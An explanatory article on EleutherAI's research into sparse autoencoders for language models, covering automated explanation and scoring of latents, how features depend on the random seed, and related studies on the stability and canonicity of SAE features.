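# EleutherAI's tests of sparse autoencoder features: automated explanation, dependence on the random seed, and transcoders

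## What are sparse autoencoders, and what did the EleutherAI researchers set out to test?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with a single hidden layer that rewrites the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks through their internal parts. An SAE for a large model may have millions of hidden units, and researchers hope that each one stands for something a person can recognise.

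Between 2024 and 2026, Gonçalo Paulo, Nora Belrose and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open language models, examined how far that hope is justified. They built software that describes the hidden units in words and scores the descriptions. They also checked whether SAEs trained on the same data learn the same features, and compared SAEs with a related tool, the transcoder.

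### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a vector of numbers called the activation. Interpreting this vector one neuron (one number) at a time often fails because some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated kinds of text. An observer can infer little about what the model is processing from the fact that such a neuron is active. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

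A leading explanation is superposition. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, with some interference between concepts. The interference stays small as long as few concepts are present at any one token. This is plausible for language, because a given concept, such as Korean or HTTP, is absent from most text. If this explanation is right, the meaningful units are directions, and a single neuron responds a little to many of them.

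Superposition may not be the only reason that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations that never occur together, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in the first two, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. This is how Bricken and colleagues explain why neurons still responded to mixtures when they trained language models with very sparse activations, which they had hoped would prevent it. They then left the language model unchanged and searched for directions in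 its activations after training.

### How an SAE rewrites one activation

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use SAEs of this form:

x̂ = D·TopK(Ex + e) + d

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. E is the encoder matrix and e is the encoder bias, a vector of constants added to the encoder's results. D and d are the decoder matrix and decoder bias. TopK keeps the k largest numbers in a vector and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses k in advance, and training adjusts E, e, D and d.

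Their main test case is Pythia 160M, a small EleutherAI model whose layers pass along vectors of 768 numbers. The SAE has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, hidden units, called latents. For each token, the encoder computes one score per latent by multiplying the 768 numbers in the activation by the matching entries in that latent's row of E, adding up the products, and adding the row's constant from e. If k = 32, for example, TopK keeps the 32 highest scores, about one in a thousand, and discards the others. Each remaining score multiplies its own column of D, which also has 768 numbers. The sum of these 32 scaled columns, plus d, is the reconstruction.

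A latent's encoder row determines what it detects, and its decoder column determines what it adds to the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues found a latent that fired on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the activation, the predicted likelihood of "s" as the next token fell more than that of any other token, as one would expect if the latent helps the model write possessives and words like "let's".

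Paulo and Belrose reserve the word "feature" for the concept that a latent may represent. Much of the literature uses "feature" and "latent" interchangeably, which makes it easy to assume that a unit in the SAE corresponds to a concept in the model.

The matrices are large. At these sizes E and D together hold about 50 million numbers, close to a third as many as the language model itself, and they cover the output of one part of one layer. (Paulo and Belrose give a ratio of 36 latents per input dimension for all their SAEs, though 32,768 divided by 768 is nearer 43.)

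The encoder has to work out 32,768 unknown values from 768 known ones, which in general has no unique answer. The problem is tractable only because nearly all the values must be zero, and even then an exact solution is impractical for large cases. An SAE uses just one matrix multiplication and a cutoff. Bricken and colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage, because a more powerful method might extract features that the language model cannot read from its own activations, whereas an SAE's encoder closely resembles a layer of the model.

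### What training rewards

The training loss for a TopK SAE is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂ across all 768 dimensions. Paulo and Belrose minimised it over 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection on which Pythia was trained. The loss measures only how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations using k latents per token. It doesn't measure whether a person could understand a latent or whether the language model uses its direction, so if latents turn out to be meaningful, that is a by-product of allowing only k of them per token.

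An SAE can score perfectly on reconstruction and sparsity without explaining anything. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and k = 1 (one active latent per activation) could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each one.

The older SAE design replaces TopK with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. ReLU by itself would allow thousands of latents to be active at once, so the designers add a penalty to the loss:

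‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here z is the vector of latent activations, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm), and λ sets the penalty's weight. Ideally, the penalty would depend on the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, and gradient-based training needs something smoother.

The substitution shrinks the latents' activations, which is easiest to see with a single latent. Suppose its decoder vector has length one and the activation to be reconstructed is a times that vector. If the latent's activation is z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. The latent's activation is therefore λ/2 too low, and any signal weaker than λ/2 disappears. Gao and colleagues list this shrinkage among their reasons for preferring TopK, which needs no penalty. TopK also lets researchers set the sparsity directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. In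 their experiments at OpenAI, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU at equal sparsity, and they scaled it to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

TopK also has drawbacks. It allots the same number of latents to every token, whether the token is a comma or a key word in a legal argument. It is also discontinuous. If k is 32, a tiny change in the activation can push the latent ranked 32nd down to 33rd, which removes its whole contribution from the reconstruction.

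### MLP outputs and the residual stream

The vector x in the formula can come from several places in a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network, or MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, a vector that runs through the model at each token. An SAE on the residual stream decomposes everything accumulated there so far, while an SAE on an MLP's output decomposes only what that MLP adds.

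In Pythia 160M both vectors have 768 numbers, so the same SAE code runs on either. The contents differ a good deal. The residual stream at the sixth layer still carries the identity of the current token and the contributions of all the earlier layers, while the sixth MLP's output is a single update. Researchers have also trained SAEs on the MLP's hidden neurons, before the MLP combines them into its output. Early and influential SAE studies made different choices:

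| Study | Language models | Main activations studied | Main SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | A one-layer transformer | Hidden neurons of the MLP | ReLU with L1 penalty |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia 70M and 410M | Residual stream | ReLU with L1 penalty |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | Residual stream | TopK |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, GPT-2, SmolLM, Llama 3.1 8B | MLP outputs | TopK |

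The distinction matters most for transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it approximates the MLP's computation, while an SAE only reconstructs the result. The natural comparison is therefore with an SAE trained on the same MLP's output. If the transcoder did better, that would not by itself be evidence against SAEs trained on the residual stream, because a transcoder does not try to reconstruct the residual stream.

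### The hope of a complete list, and the doubt

Much of the interest in SAEs comes from AI safety. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah (2023) wanted to be able to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing cannot do this, because it measures average behaviour on a sample of inputs and the claim covers every input. Olah suggested that researchers might be able to make claims about all of a model's behaviour by enumerating a complete set of its features. He called the idea vague and highly speculative.

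Even with a complete list of features, the check would take some care. A model with general knowledge of the world will have features for deception, just as it has features for murder mysteries, so finding one proves little. It would be more useful to show that no deception feature takes part in the computations that determine the model's answers to its user. This would require a list of every deception feature, because a missing one could be involved in those computations.

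Work on SAEs often assumes that there is a complete list of features to find. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that activations are sparse sums of unknown "ground truth" features, and looked for a set of learned directions that included a close match for each one. Bricken and colleagues were more cautious. They were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but added that some of their results suggested features exist beyond individual models.

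In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) doubts that a complete catalogue of a model's features exists. Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. He separates a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. He considers the weak hypothesis well supported. The strong one, combined with the assumption that people can understand each direction's meaning in isolation, would imply that a big enough catalogue describes the model completely, which Smith thinks is probably false.

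Part of Smith's case is that there is no obvious way to decide how finely to divide concepts. "Greyhound", for example, could be a separate concept or a variety of "dog". He gives another example of a model that represents coloured shapes using three colours and three shapes. Six directions describe it properly, but a large SAE could learn nine, one for each combination. The nine use less of the sparsity budget, since a red circle then activates one latent instead of two. Smith also argues that some internal variables, like the counter in a program's loop, may play a clear role in a computation without matching anything in the text, and that a network may apply the rule for how a knight moves in chess without any direction that represents it. He still used SAEs in his own work and thought they could be valuable even if only the weak hypothesis is true.

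Paulo and Belrose turned part of this dispute into an experiment. In their reading, the hope of enumerating a network's features assumes that the network has a unique, objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can uncover it. If both assumptions hold, the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, should not matter. Two SAEs trained with different seeds should learn the same features in a different order. If the features differed, at least one assumption would be wrong, but the result would not show which, because a unique decomposition might exist and SAE training might miss it. Matching features would be weaker evidence for the assumptions, since two runs of one method can share the same bias.

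### The researchers and their papers

The EleutherAI work began with a more practical problem, that nobody can read through millions of latents. In July 2024 EleutherAI published a blog post and an open software library for using language models to describe latents. The full paper followed in October 2024 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline that explains latents and scores the explanations. Paulo, Alex Mallen and Belrose of EleutherAI wrote it with Caden Juang of Northwestern University.

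Two more papers came out in January 2025. Paulo and Belrose (2025) released the first version of the seed study, which ICLR, another leading conference in the field, published in 2026. Paulo had the idea, trained the SAEs and ran the experiments, and Belrose edited his draft extensively. With Stepan Shabalin, they also released a preprint comparing transcoders with SAEs.

Two open libraries support this work. Delphi generates and scores explanations for the latents of SAEs and transcoders, as its documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, describes. Sparsify trains the SAEs and transcoders. According to its documentation, EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the developers follow the TopK recipe of Gao and colleagues, consider it better than the L1 approach in every respect, and have no plans to support L1. The seed study and the transcoder comparison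 both use the first paper's scoring methods to judge how interpretable a latent is, so any flaw in those scores also affects their results.

EleutherAI's researchers build SAEs as well as criticise them. The 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues was one of the first to apply SAEs to language models, and three of its five authors gave EleutherAI as an affiliation. The group has also released trained SAEs for other researchers to use, including a set for Llama 3 8B.

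## Can automatically written explanations show what a feature means?

Paulo and colleagues built a pipeline, which became Delphi, in which a language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, these explanations predict a latent's activity much better than chance. However, they are far too imprecise to replace the latents inside the model being studied, and later studies have found that explanations can score highly even when that model has learned nothing interesting.

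### From activations to an explanation

The pipeline starts by running a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recording where each latent is active. The choice of text limits which latents the pipeline can explain. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of latents per layer never fired on this sample. On text closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never fired.

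For each latent, the pipeline selects 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent fires, marks the active tokens and lists how strongly each one activates the latent. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, then writes a short description of the pattern. Paulo and colleagues estimate the cost at $200 for a million latents. Passages this short cannot show a pattern that spans several paragraphs, and Paulo and colleagues left latents that track such patterns for future work.

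The explanation depends on which passages it is based on. Researchers often use the ones that activate a latent most strongly. For one Gemma latent, these led to an explanation about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The latent also fires on "buff" and "Buffy", and an explanation based on passages from the whole range of activations covered those too. This broader explanation scored 0.93 on detection, a test explained below, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one.

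Sampling the whole range of activations can also produce a worse explanation. For a latent about food and leftovers, it led to a vague remark about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the strongest passages led to an explanation that scored 0.89. Across more than 500 latents, explanations based on the strongest passages were better at ruling out inactive passages but missed more of the weakly active ones. Their median detection score was slightly lower, at 0.72 compared with 0.74 for explanations based on the whole range.

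### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier. Given only the explanation, a reader should be able to tell passages that activate the latent from passages that don't. EleutherAI's blog post gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it also covers passages where the latent is inactive, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the passages with "won't".

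In detection, a language model called the scorer receives the explanation and five passages in random order, and judges whether each passage activates the latent. The full test for one latent uses 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 100 non-activating passages. If the scorer judges 80 of the activating passages and 90 of the non-activating ones correctly, its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.90. Their average, called balanced accuracy, is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

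Balanced accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy when the groups are equal in size, but the two can differ when they aren't. The first version of the pipeline used 50 active and 20 inactive passages, so a scorer that always answered yes would have had an ordinary accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether those tokens fit the explanation. In the first version, the pipeline made wrong examples by marking randomly chosen inactive tokens in passages that activate the latent.

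An explanation can score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection. The explanation for one Gemma latent described verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer could match marked words such as "is" to the description. It scored 0.43 on detection, below chance, because nearly any passage contains such a verb and the explanation does not specify the contexts in which the latent activates.

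Both tests are also lenient about context because the inactive passages come from random text, which seldom contains the word "stop". An explanation that mentions only that word would correctly rule out nearly all of them, even though the latent activates only when "don't" or "won't" is also present. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest drawing harder inactive passages from similar latents.

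### Costs and agreement with people

The older method is simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023. The scorer predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true activations. This requires much more computation. Two of the new methods are even simpler than detection:

- Surprisal scoring measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict a passage, compared with the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should help more on active passages.
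- Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and the passages into vectors, and checks whether the active passages lie closer to the explanation.

Paulo and colleagues tested which scores track human judgement by asking people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 explanations fitted passages that activated the latents. The table gives each method's Spearman rank correlation with these ratings and its estimated cost. The first three methods used Llama 70B as the scorer.

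| Method | What it tests | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Do the marked tokens fit the explanation? | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Does the passage activate the latent? | $588 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | How active is the latent on each token? | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Surprisal | Does the explanation help predict the passage? | Not given | 0.34 |
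| Embedding | Is the passage close to the explanation? | About $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing and detection match human judgments about as well as simulation does, and they cost at most a fifth as much. Because the sample of 81 is small, the gap between 0.69 and 0.60 is only weak evidence of a real difference.

SAE latents scored well above neurons. For Gemma 2 9B, the median detection score was 0.74 for latents from the larger SAE and 0.59 for neurons, even though Paulo and colleagues made the neurons sparser by counting only the 32 most active ones at each token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.83 and 0.53, so the neuron explanations were barely better than chance. A better explainer would probably not raise the scores much, since explanations by Llama 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human all had median detection scores of 0.74 or 0.75.

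### Latents that are easier to explain by their effects

Some latents have no simple pattern in the text that activates them. One latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, which is hard to describe from the preceding text. Its detection score is only 0.6. EleutherAI's blog post describes a similar latent in a Pythia model that fired on assorted function words and punctuation. The explainer found no pattern until it received a list of the tokens the latent makes more likely, which included "her", "she" and "herself".

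Intervention scoring tests explanations of this kind. The pipeline increases the latent's activation while the language model writes a few words, and also lets the model write without interference. A second language model then estimates how probable the explanation is, given each text:

S = E[log p(explanation | altered text)] − E[log p(explanation | normal text)]

Here E is the average over prompts and generated texts. A high S means that the altered text supports the explanation. The comparison has to use a fixed intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention makes the model repeat the same few words, which makes almost any latent easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues measured strength by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities.

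Latents from a trained SAE scored higher than latents from a random one. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some latents with poor descriptions of their inputs had clear effects on the output. A low detection score is therefore weak evidence that a latent is meaningless.

### Replacing latents with their explanations

If an explanation fully captured what a latent detects, one could predict the latent's activations from the explanation and the text, without the encoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. They replaced the layer's MLP with a transcoder that has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at each token. For each latent and each of 10,000 passages, Llama 3 8B used the explanation to rate from 0 to 9 how strongly the last token should activate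 the latent, making 327 million predictions in total. The predicted activations then went through the transcoder's decoder and back into Pythia.

The results were mostly negative. The transcoder by itself raised Pythia's loss to that of a version trained on a quarter of the data. Replacing all the activations with predictions from the explanations raised the loss to that of a version trained on 10–15% of the data, about the same as deleting the MLP's output. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

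The main reason is that explanations apply to too many tokens. At each token there are about a thousand inactive latents for every active one, so even with a low rate of false alarms, they outnumber the true activations. Paulo and Belrose calculate that a specificity of 99% would make about 320 latents seem active instead of 32. The actual specificity was around 80%, which by the same calculation means about 6,500 false alarms per token. The explanation in the earlier example would look good in a detection test, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but if all the explanations had its specificity of 90%, they would produce about 3,300 false alarms per token.

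Without a correction, predicting even a fifth of the latents ruined the model's performance. Paulo and Belrose therefore rescaled the predictions for each latent to match the distribution of its true activations. This set most of the false positives to zero, along with many correct predictions.

The result depends on the predictor as well as the explanations. The predictor, Llama 3 8B, is a small model, and in the pipeline study an 8B scorer did worse than a 70B one on the same explanations. The result also depends on how the predictions are rescaled. When Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to match the true activations on the test passages themselves, instead of on a larger sample, the rewritten model did better than one with the MLP's output deleted. One-sentence explanations still fell well short of reproducing the layer.

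### Judging latents without explanations

A poor score can come from a bad explanation or a bad latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed the explanation to separate the two causes in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can learn from examples when it fires, even if no one can put the pattern into words.

EleutherAI's intruder test presents five passages, four of which activate the latent, and the task is to find the intruder that doesn't. All four active passages come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so the test can also measure how clear the pattern is at weak activations. The active passages have their active tokens marked, and the intruder has a similar number of random tokens marked.

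Humans found the intruder 65% of the time, against 20% by chance, on 56 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. On the strongest activations, they found it 78% of the time. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. In the conference version, Paulo and Belrose (2026) extended the human test to 105 latents and got nearly the same results, with 64% correct and a correlation of 0.83.

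The human raters were Paulo and Belrose, who had more practice with SAE latents than most people. Because they outperformed the model on most latents, the model was probably not relying on patterns too obscure for them to see. On the original 56 latents, human intruder scores had a linear correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores, so the explanation-based scores capture part of what makes a latent recognisable to people.

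In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the same latent, but one activated it at a different strength from the other four. If activation depended only on whether a concept was present, a model could only guess which passage was different, and would be right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly active passage among four strongly active ones 51% of the time. So for many latents, strong and weak activations occur in recognisably different text, and a single explanation may not fit both.

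### High scores on untrained models

An explanation that predicts a latent's activity well may still show little about what the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which have no learned computations. They then explained and scored the latents with EleutherAI's methods.

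For the largest model, Pythia 6.9B, fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained model. For the smallest, Pythia 70M, the random versions scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced a trained model's token embeddings with random noise, using new noise each time a token appeared. Scores fell to near chance, so the method does not give high scores to every set of activations.

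This does not contradict the low scores that Paulo and colleagues found for a random SAE, which had a median of 0.54 on detection. They used an untrained SAE on a trained language model, while Heap and colleagues used trained SAEs on a random language model. A random language model still gives "small" a different vector from "tasks", and a trained SAE can find that difference. Heap and colleagues argue that if an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with a sparse z, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of new directions with the same sparse z. Real models also contain non-linear steps, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result this argument explains.

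The latents in random and trained models differ in kind even where their scores are similar. In the random models, most fired on one or a few tokens, such as "small" or "tasks". In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, and some of these latents still had good explanations. Heap and colleagues object to treating a high average score as evidence of learned, abstract features, because latents that respond to single words can produce the same average. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

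### Scoring without the explanation

A scorer might also answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE latents and their explanations. The tests came from a modified copy of the software that preceded Delphi and covered 500 random latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small.

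The active passages in these tests are 17 tokens long and nearly always have their strongest activation in the middle, so the middle token is usually marked. In the inactive passages, the marks are elsewhere. A rule that ignores the text and the explanation and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that originally scored the tests.

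Neuronpedia did not store the positions of the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software, partly by guessing which version had produced them. If the marks in inactive passages were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880, not reliably better than the language models. Another shortcut, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, scores 0.969 because inactive passages have more marks on average (3.6 against 1.9).

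Tests that Chen built with a recent version of Delphi have the same problem. Every inactive passage had a mark at the same position, but only 4.3% of active passages had one there. A rule based on that position scored 0.978. For each latent, 10 of the 50 active test passages were also among the examples shown to the explainer, which gives the explanation an unfair advantage.

Although the data contain a shortcut, the middle-token rule, the scorers rarely followed it on items where it gave the wrong answer. Each scorer had only 16 such items. Chen also tested whether the shortcut changes which latents look best, by comparing simulation scores for 49 latents on the stored passages and on passages cut at random positions. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.73, and the test did not show that the shortcut had reordered the latents. With one scorer and 49 latents, it could have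 missed a modest effect.

Chen's passages with random cuts also provide evidence that the explanations carry information. On these passages, Llama 3.1 8B's predicted activations had an average correlation of 0.194 with the true ones when it received the right explanation, and 0.019 when it received the explanation of another latent. The score on a standard test exaggerates how much information the explanations carry.

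### How stable a score is

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one setting at a time: the text collection, the random draw of activating passages, the explainer model or the wording of the explanation. Together these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did.

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means that a latent always gets the same score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. When only the wording of the explanation changed, detection reached 0.82 on Pythia 160M, but fuzzing reached only 0.24, a serious weakness in the score that agreed best with human ratings. When the sample of passages changed, detection fell to 0.18, and the ten best latents on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another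 barely more than they would by chance.

Some of this noise may come from small samples. Van der Ben and colleagues drew their examples from 320,000 tokens per text collection (10,000 sequences of 32 tokens), about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used. They also tested only one layer in each of two models. Averages varied much less than individual scores. The mean detection score on Pythia 160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. The scores are therefore better for comparing large groups of latents under identical settings, as Paulo and Belrose do in their work on random seeds and transcoders, than for picking out individual latents to trust.

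## Do two autoencoders trained on the same data find the same features?

They find some of the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the outputs of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only the random seed differed. By a strict criterion, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Later studies confirm that some latents depend heavily on the seed, but they disagree about how many do, which SAE designs are most stable, and how much the differences matter.

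### Matching the latents

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, because shuffling the rows of the encoder matrix and the columns of the decoder matrix in the same way doesn't change the reconstructions. Latent 1 in one SAE may therefore correspond to latent 20,000 in another, so any comparison of two SAEs has to begin by pairing up their latents.

The usual measure for this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose that the decoder vectors of three latents in SAE A and three in SAE B have these similarities:

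| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in autoencoder A with the most similar latent in autoencoder B. Here it matches A1 to B1, and both A2 and A3 to B2. All three similarities are above 0.7, so every latent in A seems to have a counterpart, even though nothing in A resembles B3.

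Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.25. Swapping B2 and B3 would lower the total to 1.88. The algorithm's pairing leaves only two of the three pairs above 0.7.

On real SAEs, nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm give nearly the same results. Paulo and Belrose matched essentially the same share of latents with either. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that about 98% of the latents matched by at least one method were matched by both. Nearest-neighbour matching also takes far less time and memory. For SAEs with 131,000 latents, the Hungarian algorithm took EleutherAI eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

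Paulo and Belrose run the matching twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They count a feature as shared if both matchings pair the same two latents and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in each. In the example, A2 and B2 would not count as shared if the encoder matching paired A2 with B3, or if their encoder vectors had a similarity of only 0.6.

A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. EleutherAI explained in an earlier blog post on the experiment that this cutoff excludes over 99% of the latents for which the two matchings disagree. It probably also excludes many for which they agree, since those had an average similarity of only 0.72. Even without the cutoff, when EleutherAI required only that the two matchings agree, more than 30% of latents failed in SAEs with 131,000 latents.

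### How much the SAEs shared

Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. This is the lowest overlap that Paulo and Belrose highlight, and it comes from their largest language model.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, so that they could compare each latent with those in eight other SAEs. About 35% of latents still had no counterpart. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each SAE, independently, only about 1% would remain unmatched (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). The latents must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are. The unmatched share also fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it much better than one that falls to zero.

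The latents that fired most often usually had counterparts in all the other SAEs, and the rarest usually had none. Between these extremes, firing frequency predicted matches less reliably, and many unmatched latents fired more often than the typical shared one.

The overlap between seeds was higher with fewer latents, a smaller k or longer training. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used ReLU and fewer latents, found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds.

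EleutherAI suggested in a blog post that feature absorption might be responsible for the differences. In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent covers them. For example, a latent for words starting with L might not activate on "lion" because a "lion" latent already covers that word. Two SAEs could then differ in which words their general latents miss. In the later paper, Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, partly because longer training increases both absorption and overlap. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, though the available test was designed mostly for SAEs on the residual stream.

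Many of the unshared latents have good explanations. One latent in the first SAE fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation has a detection score of 0.865. The latent matched to it in the second SAE has a similarity of only 0.10 to it, and a vague explanation about characters inside longer words, which scores 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, so it may not be typical. Most latents with low similarity had low or average scores, and latents that appeared in more of the SAEs were easier to explain on average.

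The exact figure of 42% deserves some caution, because EleutherAI's blog post reported 53% for what looks like the same experiment, with the same model, layer, number of latents, amount of data and cutoff. Only the paper states explicitly that both matchings must select the same counterpart, but this cannot account for the gap. According to the blog post, fewer than 1% of the latents on which the matchings disagree pass the cutoff, so excluding them would lower the total by less than one percentage point. Neither text explains the change.

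Paulo and Belrose attribute the dependence on the seed to the loss having many local optima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. The starting weights influence which optimum training reaches, and the jumps in the TopK activation function may make this worse. This explains why two SAEs can differ, but not by how much, and Paulo and Belrose remark that one might have expected more overlap between the optima.

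Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete and universal list of the features the model uses. Their experiment supports this for any single TopK SAE of the kind they trained, but a universal list might still exist.

### SAEs of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by varying the number of latents. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They concentrate on completeness and atomicity, while the seed study tests uniqueness.

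One test of whether an SAE's features are complete inserts latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. It used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. If an inserted latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstructions, it adds missing information, and if it worsens them, it duplicates something already there. Latents whose decoder vectors had a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to improve reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these fires on "make sure", and the smallest SAE makes larger errors than usual on text where that latent is active.

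To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 decoder vectors. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time. The parts only approximate the decoder vectors, since the meta-SAE explains 55% of their variance.

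These results fit Smith's example of an SAE that learns one latent for each coloured shape. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing the number of latents to suit the task.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that such variation is compatible with a single true set of features. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data and the sparsity, larger SAEs recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. Most of a small SAE's features should then reappear in larger ones.

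They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the decoder vectors in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different text collections shared between 26% and 59% of their decoder vectors. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the share was at most 15%.

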